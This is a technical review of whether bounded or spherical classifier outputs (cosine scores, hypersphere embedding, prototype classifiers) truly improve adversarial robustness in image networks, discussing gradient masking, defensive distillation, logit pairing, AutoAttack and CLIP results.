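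Pang and colleagues propose a different benefit of normalisation. Without it, each training step partly turns the features and partly lengthens them, and much of the lengthening goes to inputs that the network already classifies easily. Normalisation removes the lengthening. Easy inputs also contribute less once their cosines approach the maximum, so harder inputs have more influence on later training. This could improve the margins of the hard inputs, but it doesn't limit the network's slope around them.

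### Experiments that measured slope

Direct evidence is scarce. In *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, Saito and Roy (2018) trained DenseNets, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. One version minimised cross-entropy and another the squared error between the softmax probabilities and the right answer. They computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each convolutional layer. The bounds were consistently smaller with squared error, by up to a factor of three, and accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same.

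A simple calculation suggests that changing the loss can slow the growth of the logits without bounding them. When there are two classes and the correct class's logit leads by a large amount g, the gradient with respect to g is about exp(−g) in size for cross-entropy and about 4·exp(−2g) for squared error. If training could change g directly, g would grow like log t with cross-entropy and half as fast with squared error.

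However, the experiment provides little evidence about bounded outputs, because both versions ended in the same softmax and only the loss differed. The bounds also describe individual layers, not the slope of the whole network. DenseNets normally include batch normalisation, which can cancel a change in the size of the weights, so a network with smaller layer bounds isn't necessarily smoother.

The attack results don't settle this question either. On CIFAR-10, with l-infinity changes of up to 0.1 (about 25/255), the squared-error network kept 60.8% accuracy against 40 small PGD steps, while the cross-entropy network kept 4.1%. But ten larger steps with the same limit reduced the squared-error network's accuracy to 24.0%, so the first attack had missed many adversarial examples.

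Saito and Roy also tested a network with a bounded output. It passed 128 numbers through tanh and chose the class whose random codeword was nearest to the result. A standard attack that aimed for a particular wrong class succeeded on 36.8% of the CIFAR-10 images, but a version adapted to the codewords succeeded on 85.9%. The comparison of Lipschitz bounds did not include this network.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured local Lipschitz constants in otherwise identical networks with and without cosine scores. How Lipschitz constants change during training is an open problem even for ordinary networks, according to Luo and colleagues. In a model they discuss of training with random batches, gradient noise pushes up the product of the layer norms, which keeps growing near the end of training. Wrong labels in the training data lead to a lower product. This product is an upper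 bound on the network's slope, and it may rise even when the actual slope does not.

Recent work on prototype classifiers still controls slope explicitly. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) adds a penalty when the features change too much between a training input and a randomly chosen neighbour. The paper acknowledges that the penalty doesn't guarantee the intended limit on the Lipschitz constant, and that the true value will be higher in practice.

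A direct test would be to train the same network with ordinary logits and with cosine scores at several fixed values of s, keeping the training data and any attacks used in training the same. The measure for each test image would be its lead over each rival class divided by that lead's steepest slope nearby, taking the smallest result across the rivals. This ratio doesn't change when the scores are rescaled, so it would separate a real gain in robustness from the effect of smaller scores.

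## Why can bounded outputs look robust when they are not?

A bounded function is often flat near the ends of its range, where its gradient can be too small to guide an attack. For example, tanh(1000x) has a slope of about 10⁻⁸³ at x = 0.1, which rounds to zero in single precision (32-bit numbers). If the sign of this function decides the class, changing x by just over 0.1 gives a wrong answer, but an attack that starts at x = 0.1 and follows the gradient never moves. This is called gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to an attack without moving the decision boundary farther from the input.

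### How softmax hides the gradient

Most gradient attacks try to raise the cross-entropy loss. If F_i is the logit of class i, p_i its softmax probability and y the right class, the gradient of this loss is

(p_y − 1)∇F_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇F_i.

If the right class leads every other class by 30, each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻¹³. Single precision can store numbers that small, but near 1 the numbers it can store are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so p_y is rounded to exactly 1 and the term with ∇F_y disappears. The rounding to 1 starts at a lead of about 17.

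Losing that term can move the attack in the wrong direction. Suppose there are two classes and two pixels, and the gradient is (3, 0) for the right class's logit and (1, 1) for the other's. The full gradient is (1, 1) − (3, 0) = (−2, 1), so PGD lowers the first pixel and raises the second, and a step of ε cuts the right class's lead by 3ε. Without the right class's term, PGD follows (1, 1) and raises both pixels, which increases the lead by ε.

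Under an l-infinity limit, PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so a tiny nonzero gradient works as well as a large one. PGD stops moving once the gradient becomes exactly zero, which happens at a lead of roughly 87 to 103, depending on how the hardware treats the smallest numbers.

An attacker can undo this by dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction. Dividing by 10 reduces a lead of 30 to 3, which with two classes gives the wrong one a probability of about 5%. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried this on a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero in almost every entry. PGD was ineffective on the original logits but found many more adversarial examples on the rescaled ones.

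Cosine scores also saturate if the scale s is large. With ten evenly spaced prototypes, one class's score can lead another's by at most 1.11s, so the right class's term in the gradient can vanish from about s = 17, and the whole gradient can vanish from about s = 80.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. This method trains a second network to reproduce the probabilities of a first network with the same design. Both networks divide their logits by a temperature T of up to 100 during training, but the second uses T = 1 to classify new images.

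Training with T = 100 appeared to make the networks much harder to attack. An attack that could change up to 112 input values to reach a chosen wrong class succeeded against ordinary networks 95.89% of the time on MNIST and 87.89% on CIFAR-10. With T = 100, these rates fell to 0.45% and 5.11%, and accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. The average size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took the small gradients as a sign of a smoother network. They suggested that the low sensitivity at T = 100 remained in the weights at T = 1, but acknowledged that this needed more analysis.

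Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a simpler explanation. When a network's logits are divided by 100 during training, it learns to make them about 100 times larger. When the temperature T is then set to 1, the logits are no longer divided, so softmax saturates. On MNIST, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 482 in the distilled network and 5.8 in an ordinary one.

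A modified attack divided the logits by the temperature T again and chose pixels differently. It made the distilled network assign the attacker's chosen wrong class to 96.4% of images, changing 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, although it was tuned for the distilled one.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the same pair attacked distilled networks with methods that avoid the saturated loss, and succeeded on every image they tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation raised the average l2 size of the changes needed to reach a randomly chosen target class from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But on MNIST this size had almost no correlation with the temperature T (−0.05), whereas the older attack failed more often as T increased.

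*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also stopped the single-step attack used on the panda. Carlini and Wagner found that it still did so after they divided the logits by T, a result that remained unexplained. Their own l-infinity attack never failed, so the single-step attack's failure reflects a weakness in that attack, not robustness in the network. A follow-up, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

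### Saturated units inside the network

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained networks to saturate. They added a penalty that pushes each unit towards the flat part of its activation function, where a sigmoid outputs nearly 0 or 1 and a ReLU outputs 0. The idea came from branches of nerve cells that behave like switches, which small changes in input rarely flip.

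Nayebi and Ganguli tested their networks on MNIST with a single gradient step of 0.25. With the penalty, accuracy under this attack was 94.43% for a sigmoid network, 94.59% for a ReLU network and 98.45% for a convolutional one. Without it, accuracy was no higher than 6% for any of the three. They also reported that their networks resisted attacks with many steps.

In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained similar networks and looked at their gradients. In the saturated sigmoid network, the gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images, so the attack left those images unchanged. It succeeded on 62% of the remaining images.

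Brendel and Bethge recovered a usable gradient by making the sigmoids less steep while computing the attack. They then tested the original network on the altered images, and its accuracy dropped from 96.6% to 1.7%. In the ReLU network the saturation was in the softmax, so they shrank the logits instead, and accuracy dropped from 98.0% to 8.4%. They did not have the original code and did not test a convolutional network, so they could not be certain that the published networks would fail in the same way.

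Their sigmoid result also shows that dividing the logits is not always enough. If a hidden layer has saturated, the gradients of the logits are zero, and dividing by a constant leaves them at zero. Logits that pass through tanh have the same problem, but the attacker can easily avoid it by using the inputs to tanh instead. Tanh is an increasing function, so its inputs have the same order as its outputs.

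### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Small logits can also cause an attack to miss adversarial examples that exist. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed three training penalties. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of an image and its attacked version. Clean logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of two random training images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises the length of the logit vector.

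Kannan and colleagues' main claim was that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy on ImageNet to 27.9%, from 3.9% with adversarial training. They measured this against attacks that took at most ten steps and aimed at a chosen class with l-infinity changes of up to 16/255. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released network with up to 1,000 steps and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their figures came from other networks, which they had not released.

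Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested all three penalties in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). The table gives percentage accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images, for l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. "Half" and "full" refer to the share of training images that were adversarial.

| Training | PGD, 40 small steps | PGD, 200 large steps | PGD, 200 large steps, 10,000 starts | Gradient-free attack |
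|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 | 44.8 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 | 54.1 |
| Half adversarial | 95.6 | 93.1 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| Half adversarial, with pairing | 97.2 | 95.3 | 89.9 | 95.1 |
| Full adversarial | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| Full adversarial, with pairing | 96.6 | 93.8 | 85.7 | 95.7 |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing gave almost no protection. Mosbach and colleagues found that the loss around an image had many separate peaks, so PGD often stopped at a low one unless it happened to start near a higher one. Saturation probably didn't cause the apparent robustness, since squeezing keeps the logits small.

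Adversarial logit pairing did better, but its advantage was small. In the half-adversarial setting, it added 1.7 points on MNIST and 3.2 on CIFAR-10. With fully adversarial training, it lowered accuracy on both datasets under the strongest attack. Mosbach's group could not tell whether the remaining gains were real or whether the shape of the loss surface still made adversarial examples hard for the attacks to find.

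Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, traced much of the benefit of logit pairing to smaller logits. The pairing penalty is a squared difference, so a network can reduce it by shrinking all its logits. On CIFAR-10, pairing cut the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding logit squeezing to ordinary adversarial training, without pairing, recovered slightly more than half of the improvement against ten-step PGD.

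Some of that improvement was masking. Against 1,000 steps of PGD, pairing raised accuracy from 45.2% to 48.3%. Against an attack that doesn't use gradients, accuracy rose only from 45.4% to 46.1%, and with 1,000 images, a difference of 0.7 points could be chance. A combination of pairing, smaller logits and other changes reached 47.9%.

Label smoothing, which trains the network to give the wrong classes a small share of the probability, also keeps the logits close together. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) reported that either method, combined with random noise, often beat adversarial training. But when Summers and Dinneen tested a CIFAR-10 network with label smoothing alone, its accuracy fell from 34.4% against 20 PGD steps to 7.2% against 1,000. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also concludes that label smoothing gives no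 real or stable robustness. Label smoothing can also distort tests of adversarially trained networks. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately produces masking by combining label smoothing with single-step adversarial training.

### When the scale is too small

Cosine scores with a small s can mislead a cross-entropy attack even if the loss surface has a single peak. This is a derivation from the gradient formula, not an experimental finding. Because 1 − p_y is the sum of the other probabilities, the gradient can also be written as

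Σ_{i≠y} p_i (∇F_i − ∇F_y).

The attack combines one direction for each wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. For cosine scores with scale s, the weights of two classes differ by a factor of at most exp(2s), which is only about 7.4 at s = 1.

Suppose there are ten classes. The right one has a cosine of 0.6, the runner-up 0.5 and the other eight −0.2. At s = 15, the runner-up has 99.98% of the weight on the wrong classes, so the attack pushes the input almost entirely towards that class. At s = 1, the runner-up has only 20%, and the other eight share the rest.

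Suppose one pixel raises the runner-up's cosine and another raises the cosines of all eight distant classes, each by 1 per unit of change. Changing the first pixel by just over 0.1 alters the answer. But within an l2 limit of 0.2, the cross-entropy loss at s = 1 is highest when nearly all of the change goes into the second pixel. The lead over the runner-up then falls only from 0.1 to about 0.06. Even a perfect search for the highest loss would therefore find an input that is still classified correctly, and the classifier would look safe.

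With an l-infinity limit, the attack can change both pixels by the full amount, so the problem arises only when different classes require opposite changes to the same pixel. In either norm, the attacker can multiply the cosines by a larger number during the attack, or aim at one wrong class at a time.

### How AutoAttack deals with scale

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers would not have to tune an attack for each defence. It combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, starting with large steps and halving them when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which in its basic form is

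−(F_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 or adding 7 to each doesn't change the loss. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes one at a time rather than all at once.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest successful change by approximating the boundary as flat. The fourth, Square Attack, changes the image by random search and needs only the scores, not their gradients.

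Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic defences and found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining defence, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than one that the defence's designers had obtained with an attack that required far more computation.

Scale made a large difference for some networks. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack but 0% against the DLR attack. Across all 49 defences, the DLR attack was always less than 12 points worse than the best of the four attacks, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points worse.

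Defences that really flatten the loss had much smaller drops in accuracy. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and a network trained with the curvature penalty CURE fell from 41.4% to 38.5%. AutoAttack has since become a common standard. By 2022, the RobustBench leaderboard used it to rank more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

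### Testing a claim about bounded outputs

A test of bounded outputs should include a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, such as DLR. Another quick check is to multiply and divide the logits by several constants and repeat a cross-entropy attack at each scale. Rescaling doesn't change the predictions, so if accuracy under attack changes a lot, the attack is failing at the scales where accuracy is highest. The results for logit squeezing show why the attack also needs many steps, several step sizes and many random starts.

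Attacks that don't use gradients can expose saturation inside the network, which a better loss cannot repair. One defence in Croce and Hein's comparison used a classifier with discontinuous scores. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%, and the FAB attack found no adversarial examples. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy to 20.4%, and a longer search reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. But a gradient-free attack is not enough by itself. The one Mosbach's group used left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy, when its true robust accuracy was at most 5.0%.

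These checks still matter for new work. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* reports 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with l-infinity changes of up to 0.2, where networks without the slope penalty almost completely failed. However, all three attacks in its evaluation use gradients.

When a proof of robustness is available, it limits how much the attacks could have missed. For the most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's comparison, accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96% for l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. A certificate guarantees at least 93.32%, so other attacks within the same limit could lower the accuracy by at most 0.64 points.

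## Do classifiers with spherical outputs withstand attacks?

The main evidence that spherical outputs help comes from networks that also had adversarial training. Pang and colleagues added unit-length features and class weights to three kinds of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 500-step PGD attack rose by up to six percentage points, but most of this gain disappeared under other attacks.

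### Hypersphere embedding

The design is called hypersphere embedding. The last layer has no offsets, its scores are cosines, and training minimises

−log p_y, with p = softmax( s·(cos θ − m·e_y) ).

Here cos θ is the list of cosines, and m, the angular margin, works like the offset used to train 1-Lipschitz networks. With the CIFAR-10 settings of s = 15 and m = 0.2, the margin lowers the correct class's scaled score by 3.

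Pang and colleagues argue that the design improves the examples used in adversarial training. They don't claim that it lowers the network's Lipschitz constant, and they don't measure one. With two classes and no offsets, an ordinary network's lead is

‖W₀ − W₁‖ ‖z‖ cos θ,

where θ is now the angle between the features z and W₀ − W₁. An attack that follows the gradient of this lead spends part of each step changing ‖z‖, which can never change the label. Normalising the features removes that part, so the whole step goes towards turning them.

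To test this, they attacked an ordinary network with and without normalised features in the attacker's loss. Two steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 33.75% with normalisation and 50.37% without it. Normalisation therefore helps the attacker, which is useful in training because the network learns from stronger attacks. Training with hypersphere embedding and three PGD steps made the network more robust to a 20-step attack than ordinary adversarial training with seven steps did.

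Unit-length class weights address a different problem, which is that some classes appear as wrong answers far more often than others under attack. For example, attacks make a classifier mistake dogs for cats more often than for planes. This imbalance makes the weight vectors change in both length and direction during training, and fixing the length leaves only the direction to learn. The angular margin is meant to push the classes farther apart.

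### The gain depends on the attack

The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a wide 34-layer ResNet, with l-infinity changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255). The feature attack targets the feature vector instead of the class scores.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD, 500 steps | FAB | Feature attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 86.75 | 51.63 | 51.23 | 52.38 |
| The same, with hypersphere embedding | 86.19 | 57.59 | 54.45 | 52.88 |
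| Adversarial logit pairing | 87.18 | 50.13 | 50.54 | 49.55 |
| The same, with hypersphere embedding | 89.91 | 51.78 | 51.86 | 48.64 |
| TRADES | 84.62 | 54.84 | 53.58 | 55.09 |
| The same, with hypersphere embedding | 84.88 | 60.75 | 53.50 | 58.13 |

With TRADES, hypersphere embedding adds 5.9 points under PGD but nothing under FAB. With ordinary adversarial training, it adds 6.0 points under PGD, 3.2 under FAB and only 0.5 under the feature attack. The lowest figure in each row is the tightest upper limit on robust accuracy. Hypersphere embedding raises this limit by 1.7 points with ordinary adversarial training, lowers it by 0.9 with logit pairing and barely changes it with TRADES.

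The scale of the scores probably explains much of the difference. According to the paper's formulas, the PGD attack used the plain cosines (s = 1), although training had multiplied them by 15. A cross-entropy attack on such small scores pushes toward many wrong classes at once. With ten classes, the runner-up receives at most 48% of the weight that the gradient gives to wrong classes. The paper's analysis of the gradient assumes that one wrong class dominates, which can't be true at this scale.

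Pang and colleagues also ran PGD on the training loss, with s and m included. After 500 steps, networks given ordinary adversarial training kept 52.54% accuracy with hypersphere embedding and 51.63% without it. The gain therefore shrank from 6.0 points to 0.9. In the paper's formulas, the attacks generated during training also leave out s, so the network may have learned to resist this weaker version of PGD in particular.

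Two other results fit this explanation. Against 20 steps of PGD, normalising only the features gave 54.46% accuracy and normalising only the weights gave 53.93%, both close to the original 53.97%. Normalising both gave 58.95%, and only this combination forces the plain scores to stay between −1 and 1. The large gain therefore appears only when the attack's scale becomes small.

In the second result, from TRADES networks trained at different scales, the tightest bound on the scores did not give the most robust network. At s = 1, the tightest bound, the training and attack scales matched and accuracy under 20-step PGD was 50.33%, below the 56.48% of TRADES without hypersphere embedding. It rose to 62.02% at s = 15 and fell to 57.51% at s = 20. The network trained at s = 1 had the highest accuracy on unaltered images, 89.34%, so part of the difference may be the usual trade-off between accuracy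 and robustness.

Attacks that estimate the gradient from the margins between scores don't have this problem with scale. Under the longest run of one such attack, SPSA, hypersphere embedding raised accuracy by 0.3 points for both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, and lowered it by 1.3 points for logit pairing. But SPSA is weaker than the other attacks, since it left all six networks above 63% accuracy.

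Under 50 steps of PGD on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had 39.85% accuracy with hypersphere embedding and 31.39% without it. This looks like the largest gain in the paper, but all the ImageNet attack results come from PGD. If those attacks also used plain cosines, the runner-up among the thousand classes would have received less than 1% of the weight on wrong classes.

### Results under AutoAttack

AutoAttack includes attacks that don't depend on the scale of the scores. Pang and colleagues report 53.16% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network with hypersphere embedding, but give no matching figure without the embedding. Two later papers make that comparison. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) tests both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative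 Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests ordinary adversarial training on a smaller network.

The table's first four rows come from Fakorede and colleagues, who used 500 PGD steps. The last two come from Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues, who used 20. "Sphere" means hypersphere embedding. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Training | PGD, no sphere | PGD, sphere | AutoAttack, no sphere | AutoAttack, sphere |
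|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary adversarial | 51.83 | 57.49 | 51.80 | 51.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 54.84 | 60.31 | 53.06 | 52.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary adversarial | 25.35 | 27.85 | 23.89 | 23.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 25.73 | 28.62 | 24.65 | 24.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary adversarial | 52.75 | 50.77 | 48.20 | 47.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary adversarial | 29.17 | 29.35 | 24.98 | 25.73 |

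In the first four rows, hypersphere embedding raises accuracy by 2.5 to 5.7 points under PGD and lowers it by up to one point under AutoAttack. The last two rows show no large gain even under PGD, as we'd expect if that attack used the scaled scores. AutoAttack accuracy falls in five of the six comparisons and rises in the other.

These differences are too small to show that hypersphere embedding does harm. Some PGD figures in Fakorede and colleagues are identical to those in the original paper, so not every number comes from a new run. Training details also matter, since the two papers report AutoAttack accuracies of 53.16% and 51.65% for the same type of network with hypersphere embedding, a larger gap than any difference the embedding makes in the table. But the results do rule out a consistent gain of five or six points.

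### Angular regularisers

Fakorede and colleagues argue that existing adversarial training methods make too little use of the angles on the sphere. Their method adds two penalties to the cosine loss, with s = 15 and no angular margin. The first is the squared angle between the attacked image's features and the correct class's weight vector. The second is the largest cosine between each class's weight vector and any other's, averaged over all classes, which pushes neighbouring classes apart.

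On CIFAR-10, this method reached 63.28% accuracy under 500 steps of PGD, over 11 points more than ordinary adversarial training. Under AutoAttack it reached 52.69%, 0.9 points more than ordinary adversarial training and 0.4 less than TRADES. On CIFAR-100, its AutoAttack accuracy of 25.32% was the highest of the methods compared, and TRADES reached 24.65%.

On CIFAR-10, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only 0.03 points, but it lowered the accuracy of the network with angular penalties by 10.6 points.

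Penalising the angle to the right class improved robustness more than spreading the classes apart. With the cosine loss alone, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.97%. Adding the angle penalty raised it to 53.10%, while adding the penalty that spreads the classes raised it only to 51.15%. Using both gave 52.69%, which is lower than the angle penalty alone. The standard deviations over four runs were between 0.14 and 0.28 points, so the gain from the angle penalty is probably real, but the gain from spreading the classes on its own could be chance.

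### Spreading the prototypes

Several other designs rely on well-separated prototypes. In Max-Mahalanobis networks, an earlier proposal from Pang's group, the designer fixes the class centres before training so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. Ten such centres on a sphere are all about 96° apart. *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks* also fixes its prototypes before training, but Fakorede and colleagues point out that it did not address adversarial attacks.

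The 2025 method from Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues comes close to the ideal spacing and also uses adversarial training. It keeps the prototypes on a sphere of radius 40 but leaves the features free. The score of class j is

c_j·z / 40,

where c_j is its prototype. This equals the length of the features times the cosine of their angle to c_j, so the scores have no fixed upper limit. Extra terms in the loss pull the features towards the right prototype, push each prototype away from its nearest rival, and penalise differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked version. Only unaltered images move the prototypes, so that attacks don't drag them out of place.

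On CIFAR-10, the closest two prototypes were 94.5° apart, and the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.18%. In the other three networks, the closest two weight vectors were 64.9° apart after ordinary adversarial training (48.20% accuracy), 73.2° with hypersphere embedding (47.29%) and 74.1° with TRADES (49.00%). The nearly perfect spacing of the prototypes came with a lead of 0.18 points over TRADES, or 18 of the 10,000 test images, and the prototype method's other changes could account for it.

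On CIFAR-100, the new method reached 25.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below hypersphere embedding's 25.73%. Its clearest advantage was on unaltered images, where it scored 84.63% on CIFAR-10 and 59.77% on CIFAR-100, the highest among the adversarially trained networks compared.

Wider spacing between prototypes may help so little because robustness also depends on the slope of the feature extractor. Prototypes that are 30% farther apart offer no extra protection if the features also move 30% faster as the input changes.

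### CLIP without adversarial training

CLIP, which compares the directions of image and text vectors, offers a test of spherical outputs without adversarial training. It was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. *ATAC* (2025) gives CLIP's usual temperature as 0.01, which corresponds to a scale of 100.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *AGC*, tested CLIP on eight datasets, including satellite images and photographs of pets, aircraft and flowers. An attack limited to 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10, reduced average accuracy to 0.0% from 57.4% for one version and 61.4% for another. Even on Caltech101, a set of images of everyday objects, the first version's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 0.2%.

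A spherical output is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust. The test can't show whether the sphere helps a little, because there is no matching version of CLIP trained without normalisation, and the accuracy is too close to zero to reveal a small difference.

Adversarial training helps CLIP withstand attacks. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes methods that fine-tune CLIP on attacked images, and the robustness carries over to other datasets without further training.

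Li and colleagues instead propose a defence that works on the sphere and needs no training. It makes several randomly distorted copies of an image, averages their feature vectors, and moves the original image's vector along the sphere towards this average or past it. The correction is larger when the copies' vectors are close to each other but far from the original's, which suggests that someone has altered the image.

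With this defence, the two versions of CLIP averaged 82.9% and 91.4% accuracy under attack, but only 56.7% and 60.7% on unaltered images. On the satellite images, the first version scored 93.4% under attack and 30.0% when the images were unaltered.

These figures can't be the true robust accuracy. An attacker may always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the worst permitted change can't exceed accuracy on unchanged images. The attacks evidently made many images easier for the defended model to classify. One likely reason is that an attack pushes the features away from the right class, so reversing the push reveals the right answer. A fair test would attack the complete defended model, including the random copies and the correction.

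### Measuring distance instead of angle

Some prototype classifiers choose the class whose prototype is nearest in Euclidean distance, without normalising the features. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, put such a classifier on a ResNet-34 and trained the network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. The network stayed accurate under very small l-infinity changes to the images that made the accuracy of an ordinary version collapse.

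Wang attributes this to distances being less sensitive to changes in the features than inner products are. Wang also notes that a cosine classifier with normalised features has the same form as an ordinary linear layer, so the argument does not extend to cosine scores.

However, a distance classifier with one prototype per class can also be written as a linear layer. If w_j is the prototype of class j, then

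‖z − w_j‖² = ‖z‖² − 2w_j·z + ‖w_j‖².

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest prototype has the largest value of 2w_j·z − ‖w_j‖². This is a linear score with weights 2w_j and offset −‖w_j‖². Both kinds of classifier can therefore have the same decision boundaries for the same features.

Wang compares how much each score changes relative to its own size, but an attack succeeds by changing which score is highest. A real gain in robustness would have to come from training, which may find different features or put the decision boundaries in better places. An apparent gain could also arise because a gradient attack follows a different loss for each kind of score.

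### Separating the classifier from the feature extractor

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Adia Khalid Khan, Lukas Gehring and Benjamin Paaßen, 2026) tests the last layer and the slope of the feature extractor separately. It combines three final classifiers with two feature extractors, one trained normally and one trained with a penalty on its slope. The classifiers are an ordinary linear layer, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which is trained to separate classes by a large margin, and GLVQ, which picks the nearest prototype. GLVQ's prototypes are not on a sphere, so the study tests prototype classifiers more generally.

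The study's theorem applies the usual argument from margin and slope to the two parts. Suppose every feature vector within a distance ε of an input's features gets the same label, and changing the input moves its features by at most L times the size of the change. Then no input change of size up to ε/L can alter the label.

For a nearest-prototype classifier, ε is half the difference between the distances to the nearest wrong prototype and the nearest right one. If these distances are 0.5 and 0.3, ε is 0.1, and with L = 0.032 the certified radius would be about 3.1. A smaller L doesn't necessarily give a larger radius, since it also tends to bring the features and prototypes closer together.

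To encourage a small L, training adds Gaussian noise to each image x to get a neighbour x′. It then penalises any positive value of

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² − L²‖x − x′‖²,

where φ is the feature extractor. Khan's group used L = 0.032. They first trained each extractor together with a linear layer and then froze it, so all three classifiers received the same features.

On MNIST, GLVQ with the slope penalty kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at 0.20. To fool the networks, an attack by Carlini and Wagner needed an average l2 change of 0.91 for the linear layer, 1.57 for GLVQ, 1.79 for the linear layer with the slope penalty and 2.93 for GLVQ with the penalty. Switching to GLVQ multiplied the distance by about 1.7, the slope penalty multiplied it by 2.0, and together they multiplied it by 3.2, so their effects were almost independent.

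The results were weaker on colour images. On CIFAR-10, GLVQ with the slope penalty did best under PGD, but the average change needed to fool it was 0.194 with or without the penalty. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the SVM with the slope penalty did best under PGD. The average change needed to fool GLVQ rose from 0.387 to 0.414, less than one standard deviation. This rise means little, because repeating the experiment moved the same measure for the ordinary linear layer from 0.36 to 0.46.

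The slope penalty also lowered the linear classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, from 79.0% to 76.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.2% to 65.2% on Imagenette. The paper is inconsistent about whether the penalty made the linear layer and the SVM more robust on these datasets. The results section describes clear gains against small attacks, but the discussion limits the gains to MNIST.

### Why the slope is not proved

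Khan's group stress that their robustness results are empirical, because training checks the slope only on sampled pairs of images. At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs violated the slope limit on MNIST, 55% on Imagenette and 95% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the average ratio of feature change to input change was 0.081, about 2.5 times the target.

Even if every sampled pair met the target, the true slope could be far higher, because random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Suppose the features respond to only one direction in this space, with a slope of 1. A random change typically has 1/√3072 of its length in that direction, so the measured ratio is about 0.018. This is below the target of 0.032, but an attacker who knows the direction gets the full slope of 1. For small changes, the method is therefore closer to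 a Jacobian penalty, which limits the average effect over all directions, than to a limit on the steepest slope.

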